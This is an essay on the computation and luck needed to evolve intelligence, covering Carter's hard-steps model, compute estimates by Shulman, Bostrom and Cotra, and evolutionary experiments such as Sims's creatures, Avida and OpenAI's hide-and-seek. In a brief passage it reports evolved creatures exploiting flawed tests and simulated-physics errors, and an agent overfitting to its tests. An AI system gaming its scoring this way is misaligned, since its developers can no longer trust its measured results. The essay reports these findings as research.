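We also don't know whether these animals' brains could be developed much further. The methods behind a chess program, for example, are little help in building a program that can run a business. If an octopus's brain is similarly limited, we can learn little from its evolution about how hard it is to reach human-level intelligence, even though the animal seems quite versatile.

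No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems. Humans have caused many extinctions and are now the dominant tool-users, which may prevent any other species from reaching the same level. We also shouldn't expect to find an earlier case. If the first species to reach this level usually prevents others from doing so, most species that ask how hard intelligence is to evolve will be the first on their planet to reach it, however easy the last stage was. Convergent evolution therefore doesn't show how hard that stage was.

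### Carter's argument from timing

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter looked for evidence in the dates. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, compared the time that intelligence took to evolve on Earth, roughly 5 billion years, with the total lifetime of the Sun, roughly 10 billion. He then asked how long evolution would take on average if it had no deadline. Nobody could calculate this, but there were three possibilities:

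- If the average time is much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. Carter could not think of a reason for a long delay.
- If it is about the same, two apparently unrelated processes, one biological and one in the core of a star, happen to have similar timescales.
- If it is much longer, most planets never produce intelligence. The few that do must produce it before their star dies, and they will usually need a large part of the time available.

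Carter chose the last of these. If he is right, the date of our arrival is evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve. This goes further than the original objection, which is only that we can't count our existence as evidence that it is easy.

He suggested that the difficulty lay in a small number of hard steps. A hard step is an evolutionary change whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. If the expected wait is a, and the chance of success is the same each year, the probability that the step has happened by time t is

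1 − e^(−t/a), which is close to t/a when a is much longer than t

A step with an expected wait of 100 billion years has about a 1 per cent chance of happening in the first billion. For n such steps the probabilities multiply, so the chance of completing all of them by time t grows as t^n. Requiring a fixed order makes success less likely, as *Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* points out, but the chance still grows as t^n.

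Now consider only the planets that succeed before they become uninhabitable at time T. The share of them that finish by time t is

(t/T)^n

The expected waits cancel out. If intelligence took 4.4 billion years on Earth and 1.1 billion habitable years remain, T is 5.5 billion years. With seven hard steps, the share is (4.4/5.5)^7, or 0.21. This matches the 21 per cent that Shulman and Bostrom take from the economist Robin Hanson.

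The result depends a good deal on how long Earth will stay habitable. Carter assumed about 5 billion more years. In most later models, land plants last only about 1 billion, because a brighter Sun speeds up rock weathering, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. Using newer weathering data, Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024) found in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* that plants might last up to 1.86 billion years, until heat kills them. The table shows the formula's result for each of the three figures.

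| Number of hard steps | Finish as early as Earth, 1.1 billion years left | 1.86 billion left | 5 billion left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 47% |
| 2 | 64% | 49% | 22% |
| 5 | 33% | 17% | 2% |
| 7 | 21% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.1% | less than 0.001% |

Using his long window, Carter concluded there had been at least one hard step but probably no more than two. His 2007 paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, considers more. Graham and colleagues note that their longer window lowers the likely number again. Twenty hard steps would be very surprising on any of these figures.

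### What the dates can and cannot reveal

Hanson uses an example to explain why the waits cancel out. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. We hear only about the people who succeed. They open the two easy locks in about the usual time, but each of the three hard ones takes them roughly a quarter of an hour, because anyone who spent much longer on one ran out of time. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take roughly a quarter of an hour for those who succeed.

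The model therefore limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. Seven steps that each had a 1 in 100 chance would produce nearly the same dates as seven that each had a 1 in 10^143 chance, even though the second set would all succeed on only about one planet in 10^1000. The timing rules out only the versions of Hard Intelligence that involve a great many hard steps.

The same reasoning undermines the popular argument that life must start easily because it appeared so soon on Earth. In an abstract in *Robin Hanson's Working Papers with Abstracts*, Hanson explains that selection makes all the critical steps take similar lengths of time, so life could have started early even if starting was hard. Brewer and colleagues discuss a formula that accounts for the fact that life had to begin before we could observe it. If life appeared after 0.5 billion years, then under this formula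 that timing is only about 3 times as likely at the best-fitting rate, about two origins per billion years, as at an extremely low rate.

The dates are more useful for locating hard steps. On planets where intelligence evolves, such steps fall at roughly random points in the time available. If there were seven, and the last produced human intelligence just now, the other six would be scattered over the previous 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of those six fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 6 × 6/4,400, or 0.8 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer that at most one hard step has occurred since the split.

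This means that the human brain did not need a long series of improbable steps after that point. But it could still have needed one hard step, and that step could have been arbitrarily improbable. Carter's two candidates for hard steps were the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development".

Some kinds of luck don't affect the dates of evolutionary events. If nervous systems evolved quickly on every living planet, but only one design in a billion could support human-level intelligence and the first design to appear crowded out the rest, almost no planets would produce such intelligence. The few that did would show the same dates as if success had been likely, because a lucky first design would take no longer to appear than any other.

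### A history with no hard steps

Carter's argument assumes there is no good reason for a long delay. An earlier objection was that a star's lifetime and the pace of evolution may be connected. *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (2009) describes one possible link. A star's mass determines both how long it lasts and how much ultraviolet light it emits, and that light affects how fast oxygen builds up on its planets. The two timescales could then be similar without any hard steps.

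*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) makes a more detailed case from the history of Earth. It examines the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. These fit the model rather well, since they are an average of 0.84 billion years apart and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. But the main reason to think them improbable is that each seems to have happened only once, and Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations for that.

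Something that seems to have evolved only once may have evolved more often, because evidence disappears. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic structures by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If such a small group had lived and died out in the distant past, we would probably never have known.

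A step in evolution may also have happened only once because the first lineage to succeed prevented others from doing so. The first bacteria to produce oxygen may have outcompeted any later lineage before its version of the process worked properly. The oxygen that early life released also destroyed the atmosphere that life probably needed to begin.

Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of humans to a lack of oxygen in Earth's air. People can live permanently only where there is at least 53 to 59 per cent as much oxygen as there is today, and Earth does not seem to have reached that level reliably until 400 to 420 million years ago. Humans could therefore have lived here for only about the last 9 per cent of Earth's history.

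If they are right, the evolutionary argument is stronger for two reasons. Carter's reason for thinking intelligence rare disappears, and much of the time evolution took was the wait for oxygen, which engineers can skip. A rough calculation with the same formula also suggests there were few further hard steps. If 1.1 billion years remain, the window for anything that needs modern oxygen levels is about 1.5 billion years long, and intelligence appeared 0.4 billion years into it. With one hard step, intelligence would appear that early on 27 per cent of the planets where it evolves at all, but with three it would do so on only 2 per cent.

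Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires the rise of oxygen to have been fairly likely. If it was unlikely, the improbable steps are geological instead of biological, and most planets still fail to produce intelligence. The astrophysicist Mario Livio stresses in *How Special Is the Solar System?* (2018) that even a complete refutation of Carter would only remove an argument that intelligence is rare, without showing that it is common.

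Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, think two steps remain hard, the genetic code and symbolic language, because a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code. In a cell, for example, genes specify the machinery that reads genes. The code and its interpreter have to fit each other before either is stable. They compare the transition to a saddle point, like a mountain pass that a rolling ball can cross only if it arrives along a narrow line. Otherwise, the ball rolls off to one side.

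They present this as a conjecture, and they describe a narrow path without measuring its probability. But their example, language, is awkward for the evolutionary argument because it arose in the one part of our history where neither convergent evolution nor the dates can rule out a very improbable step. In simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues, cumulative culture, which belongs to the same part of our history, also evolved only under a narrow range of conditions.

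### How much of the objection remains

Unless one accepts the Self-Indication Assumption, the fact that we evolved is almost no evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the other evidence gives the premise "perhaps moderate support". I think that is about right, provided one distinguishes the points at which luck could still have played a part.

Luck before the first nervous systems is the least worrying kind. The origin of life may have been extremely improbable, but nobody building an intelligent machine has to start with a lifeless planet. Luck in the evolution of neurons is a more serious possibility, since all the clever animals we know of inherited them. Simple computer models predict the behaviour of individual neurons quite well, though they may omit something important.

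It is hard to believe that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from the first nervous systems to animals like crows and octopuses, unless the lucky step had already happened in their common ancestor. There could still have been one very hard step later, on the way to humans. How much that step would matter depends on the approach. Engineers who can give a machine human language do not need to wait for language to evolve. Someone who reruns evolution from simple animals has no such shortcut, and might produce one population after another that never gets beyond the abilities of a chimpanzee.

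## How much computation would it take to repeat evolution?

Rerunning evolution on computers would require simulating every generation, including the many in which little changes. In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom tried to estimate how much computation this would take. They assumed for the sake of argument that evolving intelligence takes no extraordinary luck, so one run would be enough, and counted the computation that nervous systems have done since they first appeared.

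### The 2012 estimate

The estimate starts with nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, because engineers have electricity and do not need to evolve the chemistry that supplies cells with energy. This leaves out most organisms, since the world contains 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells but only about 10^19 insects.

Shulman and Bostrom then counted neurons instead of animals, because evaluating the fitness function usually takes more computation than any other part of artificial evolution. To measure a simulated animal's fitness, a program must run its brain while the animal develops, learns and acts. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons and a honeybee just under a million, though most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. If every insect had as many as a fruit fly, which is probably an overestimate, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. They multiplied this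 by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10^25. Before farming, humans had fewer than one in ten million of these neurons.

To replay a billion years in one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life. If simulating one neuron at its natural speed takes c arithmetic operations per second (FLOPS), the replay needs

10^25 × 10^9 × c = 10^34 × c FLOPS

c depends on how much detail the simulation includes. The last column of the table gives the total number of operations (FLOP), calculated by multiplying by the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year. This total is the same however long the replay takes.

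| Neuron model | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for a one-year replay | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Electrically realistic neuron (Hodgkin-Huxley) | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 1.2 to 12 billion | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

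Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper bound matches their inputs, but the lower bound is a thousand times too low. They say that the simplest models need two or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less computation than 1,000 FLOPS per neuron. That is at least 1 FLOPS per neuron, which makes the minimum 10^34 FLOPS. They may have subtracted the three orders of magnitude twice, though they do not show their working.

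The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion that a century of growth in computing power would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that rate adds 15 orders of magnitude and reaches 10^31 FLOPS, which is just enough for the bottom of the printed range. With the corrected figure, the computers would still be a thousand times too slow.

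### Cotra's estimate and the computers of 2026

In 2020, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation animals' nervous systems have done over the course of evolution. According to Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, she assumed that neurons have existed for 10^16 seconds, that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, and that the average animal did as much computing as a nematode worm, about 10^4 FLOPS. Multiplying these gives 10^41 FLOP, which she called the evolution anchor.

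A billion years is closer to 3 × 10^16 seconds, which would make her total 3 × 10^41, equal to the corrected bottom of the 2012 range. The match is less impressive than it looks. Both calculations imply that all the world's brains together perform 10^25 operations per second, but Shulman and Bostrom get a figure that low only by using the neuron model that requires the least computation. A more realistic model raises their total at least a thousandfold.

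Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train software with as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She treated the evolution anchor as a soft upper limit, reasoning that methods designed by people should be at least as efficient as natural selection. She gave it a weight of 10 per cent among the six estimates she combined. Another forecaster, Marius Hobbhahn, thought evolutionary algorithms were so inefficient that he would reduce the weight to 3 per cent.

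The research institute Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP is 200 trillion times as large. The largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Huawei site is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, which puts Colossus 2 at about 1.2 million. At roughly 10^15 operations per second per H100, Colossus 2 would take nearly three trillion years to perform 10^41 operations. All the AI chips in the world, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, would take 160 billion years.

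Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run would reach 10^41 FLOP about 20 years after Grok 4. But much of this growth comes from spending more money. Anthropic, for example, now spends on computing at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, and Epoch AI reports that this spending is growing fourfold annually. After six more years of such growth, Anthropic would be spending more than the whole world economy produces. If developers had to rely on better hardware alone, improving at the pace that Shulman and Bostrom assumed, reaching 10^41 FLOP would take nearly a century.

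### What an engineer could leave out

Nobody would have to repeat everything evolution did. Both estimates start with the first neurons, so they already leave out one part that could be skipped, the biochemistry that came before. Subtracting it again would count the reduction twice.

Much of the remaining saving in computation comes from selecting programs for their ability alone, as farmers select cows for milk. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a lot of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defenses in the ongoing competition with parasites. Intelligence is also less useful where life is very dangerous, because most animals die before they can benefit from learning.

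Evolution also searches inefficiently. It keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it doesn't exploit the fact that similar mutations often have similar effects. It can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though better designs exist. A programmer who notices this can allow larger changes for a while or give the population tests that gradually get harder.

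Shorter tests might save the most computation. Suppose a simulated insect lives for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds. If a 26-second test showed how capable it was, the programmer could cut the computation per insect by a factor of 100,000. Short tests could work for reflexes, but they seem less likely to work for the abilities that matter most to general intelligence, such as learning a trade or building up knowledge over years. Testing those may require simulating a good part of those years.

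The environment can be simpler too. AI programs have long worked in abstract settings such as symbolic mathematics and games, and Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a close copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. They would favour an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning and general problem-solving more than fast reflexes and sharp eyesight.

They found no basis for estimating how much computation all this would save, and wrote that it "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". At the corrected low end of 3 × 10^41 FLOP, if the saving were 5 orders of magnitude, the remaining computation would take all the world's AI chips about five million years. With a saving of 10 orders, it would take them 50 years, and with 25, a single chip could do it in about half a minute. With the most detailed neuron models, even a saving of 25 orders would leave 4 × 10^26 FLOP,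 nearly as much as training Grok 4 took.

This estimate is too wide to settle whether the project is feasible. It does show that a full replay with no savings is out of reach. The half-minute figure can't be right, because researchers have run evolutionary searches for far longer without producing human-level intelligence. Almost everything in between remains possible. Multiplying the separate savings together overstates the total, because the savings overlap. For instance, an engineer who stops simulating animals with lethal mutations has fewer lives left to shorten.

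### What the estimates leave out

Both estimates cover only brains. Evolution took place in an existing physical world, but a programmer has to simulate one, along with the bodies through which animals act on it. Ahuja and Schmidt collected attempts to estimate this additional computation. Nuño Sempere's additions start at 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is too small to change Cotra's total, while a blogger who proposed simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule arrived at 10^60 FLOP.

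How much simulating a body and its surroundings adds to the total depends on the neuron model. At 1 FLOPS per neuron, a fruit fly's brain takes 100,000 FLOPS. If its body and surroundings took 100 million FLOPS, they would increase the total about a thousandfold. With the most detailed neuron model, the brain alone would take about 10^15 FLOPS, and the same body and surroundings would add almost nothing. Leaving them out therefore matters most at the low end of the range, where Cotra's estimate lies, so it is doubtful that 10^41 is an upper limit, even a soft one.

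Shulman and Bostrom considered using robots in the real world instead of a simulation, but robots can't live faster than real time, so important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

The estimates count the neurons of all animals, so they include every animal's rivals, predators and prey. An engineer could save that computing by testing each program alone on a fixed set of puzzles, but this would also remove the opponents whose improvement could have kept making the problem harder.

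Failed runs add to the computation needed. If evolution on a planet like ours produces intelligence only one time in a million, a faithful replay needs about a million attempts, which adds six orders of magnitude to the computation. Ege Erdil, whose argument Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, suggested that allowing for this luck could raise Cotra's figure to as much as 10^47, and a sufficiently improbable evolutionary step could raise it without limit. Runs can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as the unsuitable starting point that made the brain disappear in González-Forero's simulations.

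Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish between the computation evolution used and the computation people would need to evolve intelligence with modern methods. They spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest world in which intelligence might evolve, then gave up, partly because the answer would no longer rest on what happened in history. Every reduction an engineer might claim has the same problem. The historical total is based on counts of animals and neurons, and adjusting it for a practical project means replacing some of that evidence with guesses.

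### How much can selection add in one generation?

The number of operations doesn't measure how much useful design they produce. Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough estimate by Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. If each had been a random guess at a complete genome, even 10^40 guesses would have been enough to get only about 133 yes-or-no choices right, since 2^133 is about 10^40. Selection does far better because it keeps partial successes and builds on them, but it can add only a limited amount at a time.

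Selection is usually measured in bits, each equal to one yes-or-no choice. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with 16 children, of whom on average only 2 reproduce. Selection keeps one child in eight, which amounts to 3 bits in total across all the species' genes. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, gives a general rule he derived in 1995. If each pair has N offspring, useful design cannot increase over the long term by more than about log2(N/2) bits per generation, with or without sexual reproduction.

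In 1999, the physicist David MacKay calculated that a species can gain information from selection much faster if it reproduces sexually. In his model, a genome consists of G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation and the fitter half survives. The population gains at most about 1 bit per generation if new variation comes only from mutation, but it can gain on the order of √G bits if parents also recombine their genes.

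If genomes with 10,000 positions are set at random, the average individual has 5,000 good positions, and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is 50. The fitter half of the population averages about 40 more good positions than the whole, so one round of selection gains about 40 bits, one for each extra good position. Without sex, these gains soon run out, because the population fills up with copies of its few best genomes and further progress depends on new useful mutations. With sex, two parents whose good positions lie in different places can have a child with more than either. This reshuffling restores most of the spread, so the next round of selection can gain nearly as much again. A large population would reach an almost perfect genome in a few hundred generations, compared with 5,000 generations at 1 bit per generation.

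Worden takes the human genome to hold about 10^8 bits. For a genome of that size, MacKay's formula allows a gain of up to 10,000 bits per generation. Worden's rule allows a few bits at most, and he expects the brain to gain less than one. At that rate, with 20-year generations, the brain could have gained no more than 100,000 bits of new design in the past 2 million years, about as much as a few pages of plain text. Worden concludes that nearly all the design of the human brain was already present in earlier mammals. If he is right, an engineer who had already built something like a mammal's brain would have little design left to add, though it could still be very hard to find.

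Worden's main objection to MacKay is that fitness is not a sum of separate contributions. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell works only if every enzyme in it works, so he argues that fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. This objection is weaker than he thinks. MacKay's selection depends only on which individuals rank in the fitter half, and when all the factors are above zero, ranking by a product is the same as ranking by the sum of their logarithms, so recombination would still help. Recombination fails when changes are useful only in combination, because a child may inherit one of them without the others. Worden describes the wiring of the brain in these terms, and his objection is strong there. He also concedes that his own derivation is not rigorous.

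*Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations* reports a large benefit in another model and notes that experiments with microorganisms qualitatively agree. But this model also assumes that contributions to fitness add up, so it doesn't show how much recombination helps when parts have to fit together. Ashby's search in stages depended on the same condition, and nobody has measured how far the control loops in a brain meet it.

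By Cotra's total, evolution used 10^33 operations for each useful bit it gained, even if all 10^8 bits of the human genome are useful and our ancestors acquired every one of them since the first neurons. Nearly all of that computation took place in animals that were not our ancestors. An engineer who wanted to simulate only the successful line would have no way to identify it in advance, and would leave out the predators and rivals that our ancestors had to outdo.

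### One score or a million corrections

Artificial evolution has a similar limit. A fitness function gives one score to a whole program, and choosing the best of 1,000 programs supplies at most 10 bits of information. Choosing the best of a million supplies at most 20, so testing a thousand times as many programs only doubles the information.

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, gets much more information from each test than selection does. Suppose a network with a million adjustable numbers, called parameters, predicts a temperature of 18 degrees and the true value is 15. Selection would use this error only to rank the network against others. In gradient descent, the computer works backwards through the calculation to find how much a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error. This takes roughly twice as much computation as the prediction.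 Changing one parameter at a time to get the same information would take a million further predictions. The computer then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the directions that reduce the error, and repeats the process with another example.

A million corrections provide fewer than a million bits of useful design, since many are tiny or apply only to the example at hand. Still, the advantage is large enough that developers train today's large language models with such corrections, which avoids the computation needed to replay evolution.

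To use gradient descent, people must supply a measure of error that changes by small, calculable amounts when the parameters change slightly. They normally also have to choose the network's layout beforehand. Selection can work with only a final score, even when no one can trace a failure to its cause, and it can change the layout as well.

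## What has evolution produced when run on computers?

A programmer can try selection on anything that a computer can vary and score. Researchers have used it to produce simulated bodies that swim, small artificial nervous systems that tell shapes apart, and programs that copy themselves. Nobody has used it to produce general intelligence from scratch, but the experiments show what selection can do with linked control loops with modest resources, and where it tends to stop.

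### Evolving bodies and controllers

The closest tests of the claim are experiments that evolve a controller, the part of an artificial creature that turns sensor readings into movements. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved both the controllers and the bodies of creatures in a simulated physical world.

Each creature is a set of blocks connected by joints. Its genome lists the kinds of block, how they attach, and a small control circuit for each kind. The circuit can contain sensors for joint angles, touch and light, and units that add, compare or store signals or produce a rhythm. When the program grows a creature with four identical flippers, it copies the circuit along with the flipper. Adjacent blocks can exchange signals, and a central set of units can coordinate the whole body. Sims's design therefore let evolution copy and link control loops directly.

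With a population of 300, one generation goes as follows:

1. The program grows a creature from each genome and rejects any with too many blocks or with blocks that overlap.
2. It places each remaining creature in simulated water or on simulated ground for about 10 seconds.
3. The fitness function gives the creature a score, such as its swimming speed.
4. The 60 creatures with the highest scores survive, and the program deletes the rest.
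5. The survivors produce 240 offspring, and those with higher scores produce more. About 40 per cent of the offspring have one parent, and the others combine parts of two parents' genomes.
6. Random mutations change some of the numbers in the new genomes, add blocks or redirect connections.

A run of 100 generations tests about 24,000 creatures, which took around three hours on a 32-processor computer of the time.

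In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims selected some creatures for swimming, walking or jumping, and others for following a target or winning control of a green cube. Some swimmers paddled with flippers and others wound through the water like snakes. On land, creatures crawled, hopped or rocked themselves forward. Some of these may not have been controlling anything in the strict sense, since a fixed paddling rhythm moves a body forward without any target. The creatures that followed a light are better examples of control. Some had fins that steered them towards the light from wherever they started, which takes a loop that senses the difference between the creature's heading and the direction of the light and acts to reduce it.

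Selection also favored creatures that exploited flaws in the tests. A tall creature could reach a high speed on land by falling over, so Sims let each creature collapse before measuring its speed. Creatures could also benefit as much from errors in the simulated physics that supplied free energy as from good legs.

The computer scientist Randall Beer evolved something much simpler and then worked out in detail how it worked. In his *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), the agent slides left and right while objects fall towards it, and it has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It has seven lines of sight, each with a sensory neuron that becomes more excited as an object on that line gets closer. These neurons feed five fully interconnected neurons, which drive two motor neurons that push the agent in opposite directions. The genome sets the connection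 strengths, how quickly each neuron responds and a few other numbers.

Fitness was the agent's average score over 24 falling objects. The agent scored more for ending up close to a circle or far from a diamond. Seven of the 14 runs produced an agent that scored above 90 per cent. The best agent, after 80 generations, scored 99.8 per cent on the 24 tests and 97.1 per cent on 10,000 objects dropped from random positions. Many of its failures with circles occurred at starting positions between those used in the 24 tests, so selection had fitted it partly to the tests rather than the task.

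The agent first moves to centre the object in its view, then sweeps from side to side beneath it. Each movement changes what the eye receives, which changes the next movement. Under a circle, the sweeps get smaller until the agent stops, while under a diamond they end in a large swing away. Beer did not need to describe this as consulting an internal model of the object, and he uses the case to question whether explanations of behaviour need internal representations. This fits the theorems that connect detailed world models with having many multi-step goals, since the agent has only one short task.

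Johnson, Philippides and Husbands, in *Active Shape Discrimination with Physical Reservoir Computers*, later replaced the neural network in this task with a network of masses, springs and dampers, which showed that a body without a nervous system could perform the task. This makes the original result a more impressive demonstration of what feedback can do, but less of a step towards general intelligence.

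### Programs that copy themselves

Sims and Beer both chose what to reward. The biologist Thomas Ray set no reward in Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs reproduce by copying their own code. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how Ray wrote the first self-replicating program by hand, then let its mutated descendants compete for memory and processor time. Programs that copied themselves successfully became more common.

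Some of the descendants were parasites, which reproduced by using other programs' copying code instead of carrying their own. Others lived in symbiosis. Nobody had programmed either relationship. The programs had become part of one another's surroundings and created new selection pressures, as the premise about complex surroundings would suggest. But a program in Tierra can do well by copying itself efficiently, and other abilities bring it little advantage. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) calls Tierra's dynamics "limited but interesting".

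In a later system, Avida, programs can earn extra processor time, which works as energy, by performing logical functions on strings of 32 ones and zeros. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how something complicated can evolve in small steps.

The hardest of the nine rewarded functions was EQU, short for "equals". A program performs it by reading two strings and producing a third, with a 1 wherever the two agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The programs had only one logical instruction, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five of these operations in the right arrangement, while the other eight functions require between one and four.

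Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but could not perform any of the functions, and evolved for roughly 16,000 generations. The researchers varied which functions earned energy.

| Functions that earned energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
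| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations that received energy only for performing EQU evolved shorter programs that reproduced faster. Each therefore tested more genomes, about 21 million different ones, compared with 12 million when all nine functions were rewarded. They still failed to evolve EQU, because selection did not favor any simpler functions that could lead to it. No single simpler function was necessary, however, since EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two the researchers left unrewarded.

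In one population, Lenski and colleagues traced every mutation that led to EQU. The first program to perform it had 60 instructions, 35 of which were necessary for EQU, and 22 of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. This is the staged search that Ashby described, in which parts are useful before the whole exists. But the mutation just before the successful one destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the program that performed EQU, it could no longer do so.

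Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions on which EQU could build. They reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. This defends Darwin well, but it is less helpful to an engineer, who has to find such stages for general intelligence. The rewards were also enormous. Each simple function at least doubled a program's energy supply, EQU multiplied it by 32, and these gains multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine functions received more than 33 million times as much energy as one of the same length that performed none. It is hard to think of an animal that gains as much from learning a skill. EQU is also a small achievement by a programmer's standards, since the researchers wrote a version with 19 instructions.

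### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a hand-written replicator. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wanted to know whether one could appear without a designer. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long. In their simple programming language, only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. These move pointers, change or copy bytes, and start or end loops.

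In each round the computer joins programs in random pairs, runs each pair as one program, and then separates the halves. While a pair runs, either half can overwrite part of the other. There is no fitness function, but a program that copies itself over its partner will become more common. In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-replicators took over the population within 16,000 rounds. They took over about as often without random mutation. Only 3 of 1,000 shorter runs had a takeover within 128 rounds, so lucky starting programs explained few of the cases. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and each other.

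Two of those researchers and three others have since revised that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a test that can recognise a replicator as soon as it appears, without waiting for it to take over. They then compared the soup with processes in which programs never interact.

| How the programs changed | Average number of programs tested before the first replicator |
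|---|---|
| Pairs of programs ran together and rewrote each other | 5 million |
| Each program was completely new, with all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Each was completely new, with instructions making up about half of its bytes | 450,000 |
| As above, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |
| About 1 byte in 100 changed each round, with all values equally likely | 440 million |
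| About 1 byte in 100 changed each round, drawn half from the instructions and the value 64 | 990,000 |

The value 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long, so a pointer that starts there is at the beginning of the partner, where a copy has to go.

Simple random changes therefore find replicators faster than interaction does, if someone chooses suitable bytes. Without that choice, small mutations are nearly 90 times slower than the soup. The improvement comes mostly from what the researchers knew about the language. An engineer's knowledge could shorten other evolutionary searches in the same way. A replicator still needs interaction to spread, because a program that never interacts with another has nowhere to copy itself.

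The choice of language also affects whether replicators appear. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, and saw no replicators after billions of program runs. The shortest one they could write by hand was 60 bytes. A variant of SUBLEQ allowed a 25-byte replicator, but none appeared there either. Replicators spread readily in both languages once the researchers had put one in, so the obstacle was getting the first one to arise.

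These experiments suggest that selection can start easily in a suitable programming language, though an engineer could always have written the first replicator. What happened afterwards is less encouraging. The replicators kept competing and changing, and some soups supported several varieties for a long time, but they competed at copying themselves. Nothing in a soup of bytes rewards a program for finding food, predicting a rival or making a tool.

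### Rivals and tools

OpenAI built a world that does reward some of these things. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, ramps and movable boxes. At each step, hiders gained a point if all of them were hidden and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite score. The hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move, and either team could lock an object in place so that only that team could unlock it. The agents received no reward for touching objects.

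| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the beginning | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
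| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

Each strategy created the problem that the next one solved. An arms race like this could keep favouring intelligence after a fixed problem would have stopped doing so. Here it led to tool use, even though using tools earned no reward. Teammates also divided the work, and each hider often fetched its own box.

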